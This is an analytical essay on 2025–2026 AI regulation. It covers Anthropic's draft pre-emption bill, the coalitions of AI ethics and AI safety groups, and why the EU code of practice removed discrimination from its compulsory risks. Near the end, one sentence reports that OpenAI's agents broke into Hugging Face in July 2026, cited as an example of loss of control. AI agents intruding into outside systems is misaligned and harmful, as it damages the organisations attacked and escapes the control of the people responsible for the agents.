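Safety advocates reacted angrily. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects many of their responses. Calvin, who had been fairly content with the FRONTIER Act, thought Anthropic's version would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they already were. The draft appeared to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, a New York politician, quoted the company's own policy framework from June, under which Congress should not override the states unless federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He read the draft as weaker than both the framework and, in places, existing state law.

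Bullock was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He found it odd that evaluators would need no licence. Companies choose and pay their evaluators, so without licensing the evaluators might compete to be the least troublesome. But he thought the weak blocking power was defensible, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had reason to think about this, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

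Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that pre-emption in AI safety should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a laboratory is able to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved state laws on children and whistleblowers, as well as state common law on liability. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it missed the main point, that the proposed federal standard was not strong.

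The dispute shows how people value state laws, but it divided safety advocates from a safety-minded company more than it divided AI safety from AI ethics. Calvin and Bullock thought the states' authority could be traded away, but that Anthropic was asking for too little in return. Even the Demand Progress signatories, who wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, left open the possibility of replacing state laws, provided the federal law was "far stronger" in each area it took over.

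The groups' priorities are most likely to conflict over that proviso. An organisation concerned only with catastrophe can accept a federal law that deals with catastrophe very well and covers nothing else, but a civil-rights group gets nothing from such a law and may fear that it will set a precedent for the next bill. So far the groups have not had to choose between each other's aims, because the FRONTIER Act is narrowly drafted.

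### Floors, workers and chatbots

Opposing the same provision led some of the groups to make joint proposals. In the spring of 2026, about 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference, Data & Society, Encode AI and ARI, and the Future of Life Institute added its name later. The letter covers discrimination, workplace surveillance and job losses, but not extinction. Safety groups signed it, which is the opposite of what critics of the 2023 open letters expected of them.

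The signatories commit to very little, though. They praise members of Congress who have introduced bills on civil rights, surveillance and labour statistics, but don't ask Congress to pass any of them. Stix and Maas warned about agreement at this level. The People-First Chatbot Act of July 2026 is more specific and would let people sue over harm from chatbots. Teachers, parents' groups and the conservative Institute for Family Studies support it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). But the bill covers only a small part of what either AI camp wants.

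The allies agree less on more ambitious remedies. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for strict limits on AI. Texas Public Radio reports that Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete break with China over AI technology.

Some safety advocates have also been wary of a broad alliance, for a reason that mirrors the distraction argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes their long-standing worry that jobs and surveillance would push extinction out of legislation. The article argues instead that public anger about present problems may be what gets extinction onto the agenda. The record on pre-emption doesn't fully fit either view, because the alliance helped save the state laws on catastrophic risk, but mostly by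 talking about children, workers and consumers.

### Other reasons why pre-emption failed

The coalition had powerful allies whose reasons had little to do with AI. State legislators did not want to lose their power to make laws. During the 2025 fight, 260 of them, from all 50 states and including 130 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the ban, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to Trump's order because "an executive order can't block states", as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In Utah, opposing the White House did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a primary four months after a White House letter killed his bill.

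Sixty-five percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said in an Annenberg survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The early attempts at pre-emption were also easy to attack because they offered nothing to replace the state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said the most common criticism of the ban was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

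The coalition's task was also easier than the one Stix and Maas had in mind, because it had to stop Congress from acting, and Congress usually fails to act on AI anyway. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the California Democrat Sam Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Congress has not enacted those either. The joint letters may still have made a difference, particularly in June 2025, when the compromise on child safety might otherwise have survived. But governors, state legislators and public opinion were on the same side, so it is impossible to say how much the AI ethics and AI safety groups contributed to the result.

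### The position in December 2026

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In a summary released on 19 November, Trahan proposes "floor preemption", which the coalition had been asking for. The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place.

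A federal floor, which would let states keep more protective laws, may be difficult to apply. If a state requires stricter audits than the federal law but gives companies more time to report incidents, someone will have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. A floor also gives companies less of the uniformity they want, so they have less reason to support a bill that includes one.

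Trahan will probably need some Republican votes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. At the panel in December, Schruers expected some federal legislation but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia had little confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, did not expect one either. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.

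## The European code of practice and the choice of which risks are mandatory

In the American fight over pre-emption, AI ethics and AI safety groups seldom had to choose between their aims. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models is a harder case, because its drafters had to decide which risks every developer must assess. They put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list in November 2024, kept it there in December and removed it in March 2025. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control stayed on the list throughout. Stix and Maas thought that conflicts between the camps were often overstated, but here the drafters seem to have dropped the ethics camp's main concern while keeping the safety camp's concerns.

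### The rules for models with "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The European Commission can add other models to this group.

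Under the Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore covers harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, but only if the risk is "specific" to those capabilities, and much of the legal argument was about that word.

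The code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code, including Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics, AI safety experts and civil-society organisations. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), two of whom took part, put the number at close to 1,000 in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*.

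### Six compulsory risks become four

The table shows how each version of the code treated some of the risks. "Consider" means that developers had to think about a risk but needed to assess it fully only if they concluded it was systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
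| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Consider |
| Privacy | Optional | Consider | Optional | Consider |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Undecided | Consider | Optional | Consider |

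The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) listed six compulsory risks, including the use of AI to automate AI research and "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated research into the risk of losing human oversight. It kept discrimination but limited the entry to "model propensities", the tendencies of the model itself, and excluded deliberate misuse. One of its examples was a model whose illegal patterns carry over into many products built on it.

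The third draft moved discrimination to a list of other risks. Developers were to consider these if they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select them for full assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. Developers also had to define unacceptable levels of the four compulsory risks, but doing so for the other risks became "optional", as the drafters wrote in a commentary quoted by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues.

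The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept the same four compulsory risks but made the duty to consider other risks somewhat firmer. Suppose a company has a new model that could help someone make a pathogen, and that also ranks male job applicants above equally qualified women. For the pathogen risk, the company must work out how the harm might come about, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before release. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

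For the job applicants, the company first lists possible risks, and it must "draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. It then checks whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If last year's weaker model ranked women just as unfairly, the company could conclude that the bias is not specific to the newest abilities and assess it no further. Outside evaluators might then miss the bias too. In March 2025, civil-society groups warned in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that these evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified.

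Rights do appear elsewhere in the final code. It lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can lead to systemic risks, and its entry on manipulation mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise, but describes the four compulsory risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns.

### The legal reasons

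The drafters appear to have treated "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as a test that each risk must pass. Discrimination seemed to fail it because weaker models discriminate too. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objects in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this ignores how widely a model is used. A bias does far more damage in a model that thousands of products depend on than in one that hardly anyone uses. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but became more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination grows with a model's abilities and would pass the drafters' test.

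The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the code by its wording, context and purpose. Applying the same methods to systemic risk gives conflicting results. The wording gives the drafters some support, since "specific" has to exclude something. But the context favours CDT, because the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination when it explains what systemic risks are.

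Several politicians who negotiated the Act agreed with CDT. They wrote to the Commission that they had never intended this part of the code to be voluntary, according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). One of them, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Kim van Sparrentak, wrote that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary". The negotiators' recollection is good evidence of what they meant, but a court would start from the text they adopted, which is ambiguous.

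The drafters' other legal reason was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data-protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. CDT found gaps in each of these. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for hiring software apply to the company that sells it, which must reduce only the risks it can reasonably address through design or technical information. If bias in the software comes from another company's model, the seller may be unable to remove it, and the draft gave the seller little right to know how the developer had trained the model.

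These gaps are serious, but the division of labour has some merit. The seller can test the finished product on realistic applications, and the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know who will use it or for what.

### Measurement, evidence and moral priority

That problem is also a pragmatic reason for treating discrimination differently, but difficulty of measurement can't explain why the drafters changed their minds in March. Whether a model causes unfair hiring depends partly on the employer, who decides what to ask it and when to overrule it. Dangerous knowledge of biology is easier to test in the model itself. In the second draft, in December, the drafters said they had chosen risks that developers could meaningfully assess and for which some methods already existed or could be developed, and they still kept discrimination among them. Researchers also had years of experience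 in measuring bias by then, while tests for loss of control were new.

The available evidence explains the choice even less well, because the evidence on discrimination was strong. Commenting on the first draft, CDT (2024) contrasted documented bias in existing models with "theoretical" risks, which it thought the drafters had included because of their potentially catastrophic scope. It wanted them to weigh probability and severity explicitly and to broaden the entry on discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company's comments on the third draft, raised a related worry about defining risks "outside of an established scientific consensus".

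The final code includes the precautionary principle, under which developers should take a risk seriously even when the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This is Rudner's point that the evidence one needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. The principle justifies including loss of control, but not leaving out discrimination. The gap in evidence has also narrowed since then. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts said the incident illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks.

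Moral priority probably mattered more than the drafters acknowledged. In the first draft, they listed "gradual" and "sudden" only as ways a risk might develop. In the second, they made speed a consideration in choosing which risks to include, along with irreversibility, the potential to set off other harms, and the possibility that a few people could cause enormous damage. An epidemic fits that description much better than software that unfairly deprives people of jobs one at a time.

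These criteria have a practical rationale, since a fast disaster leaves no time to correct mistakes. But slow injustices can add up to as much harm, and Prunkl and Whittlestone had pointed out that entrenched inequality might be very hard to reverse. The drafters' criteria also don't include who suffers the harm, which someone who gives priority to the worst off could reasonably have given more weight. Choosing the criteria was therefore partly a value judgment, although the drafters described some of them as "practice-oriented" and others as properties of the risks.

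### Pressure from companies

The need to get companies to sign explains the timing better than any of these reasons. Several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Fortune (2025) reports that leading American AI companies had lobbied harder against parts of the Act, and that the Trump administration was also applying pressure. At a workshop for civil-society groups in March, an unnamed participant spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, who report the remark, concluded that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests".

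This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that any company asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the mandatory risks. Industry was also not satisfied with the result. A representative of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said the third draft had made only "limited progress", according to Creatives Unite's *The AI Code of Practice of The EU Focuses on Transparency*.

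However, another change in the third draft makes the explanation more plausible. The second draft had encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed. CDT points out that the third required companies to publish them only where this was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. AI safety researchers want to read those documents as much as anyone, so drafters who simply preferred AI safety to AI ethics would have had no reason to make this concession.

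### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Soares reports that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta did not sign the code.

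The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

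In Mondaq's description, neither set asked companies how they had decided whether discrimination was a systemic risk. Companies that build products on someone else's model can now report suspected violations to the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. This might help a hiring-software company that discovers a bias in the model, but only if the AI Office thinks the model's developer had a duty to look for it.

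Meanwhile, the EU postponed the rules the drafters had relied on. The AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, moved the start of the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The study *It's complicated* (2025) found that most of the Act's provisions on discrimination are in the rules for high-risk systems.

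The drafters left discrimination largely to other rules, and the most important of those will now start 16 months late, while the Commission can already enforce the duties on advanced models. The drafters could not have known about this delay in March 2025, but it makes their reasoning look much weaker. Employers must still obey older European laws against discrimination, whether or not they use AI. But those laws mostly help people after they have been harmed, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software caused the rejection.

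### Did AI ethics lose ground to AI safety?

It did on the list of compulsory risks. Some people also suspected that this was deliberate. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) describes a concern that the drafting process was a "Trojan Horse" for bypassing the EU's normal procedures. According to one rumour, companies could disregard the Act itself if they met the demands of people who believed in the dangers of artificial general intelligence.

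Outside that list, AI ethics did better. The Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duty to publish a summary of training data partly meets a demand that Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023. The Act's disclosure rule for deepfakes took effect in August 2026, and chatbots must now be identified as AI.

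The Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In the third draft of the code, developers could choose whether to assess these harms, so victims now have more protection than the compulsory list would have given them.

Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators who had protested in March 2025, was fairly satisfied with the final code. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had won "important concessions". He had helped to write the Act and had reasons to want the code to succeed, but his verdict fits the small improvement between the third draft and the final text.

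AI safety also probably did not gain at the expense of AI ethics. The first two drafts listed both discrimination and loss of control as mandatory risks, so there was room for both. No AI safety organisation appears to have asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the list. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio edited, covers bias and privacy as well as more extreme dangers. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a study of safety measures, counted discrimination among four categories of systemic risk in the Act.

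A simpler explanation is that the four remaining risks were easier for companies to accept. Silva and Oduro found that most companies' own safety frameworks already covered three of the four but not discrimination. AI safety researchers had done much to establish those frameworks, so their earlier success may have indirectly helped keep those risks mandatory. Drafters who needed a shorter list that companies would accept could have dropped discrimination first without thinking it less important.

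If so, the trade-off between covering discrimination and covering loss of control was real, but it arose because the code was voluntary and had to be limited to duties that companies would agree to. Slaughter and May explain that the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate. Those rules would have been binding without the companies' signatures and could have required companies to address all five risks, although the companies would certainly have lobbied against them too.
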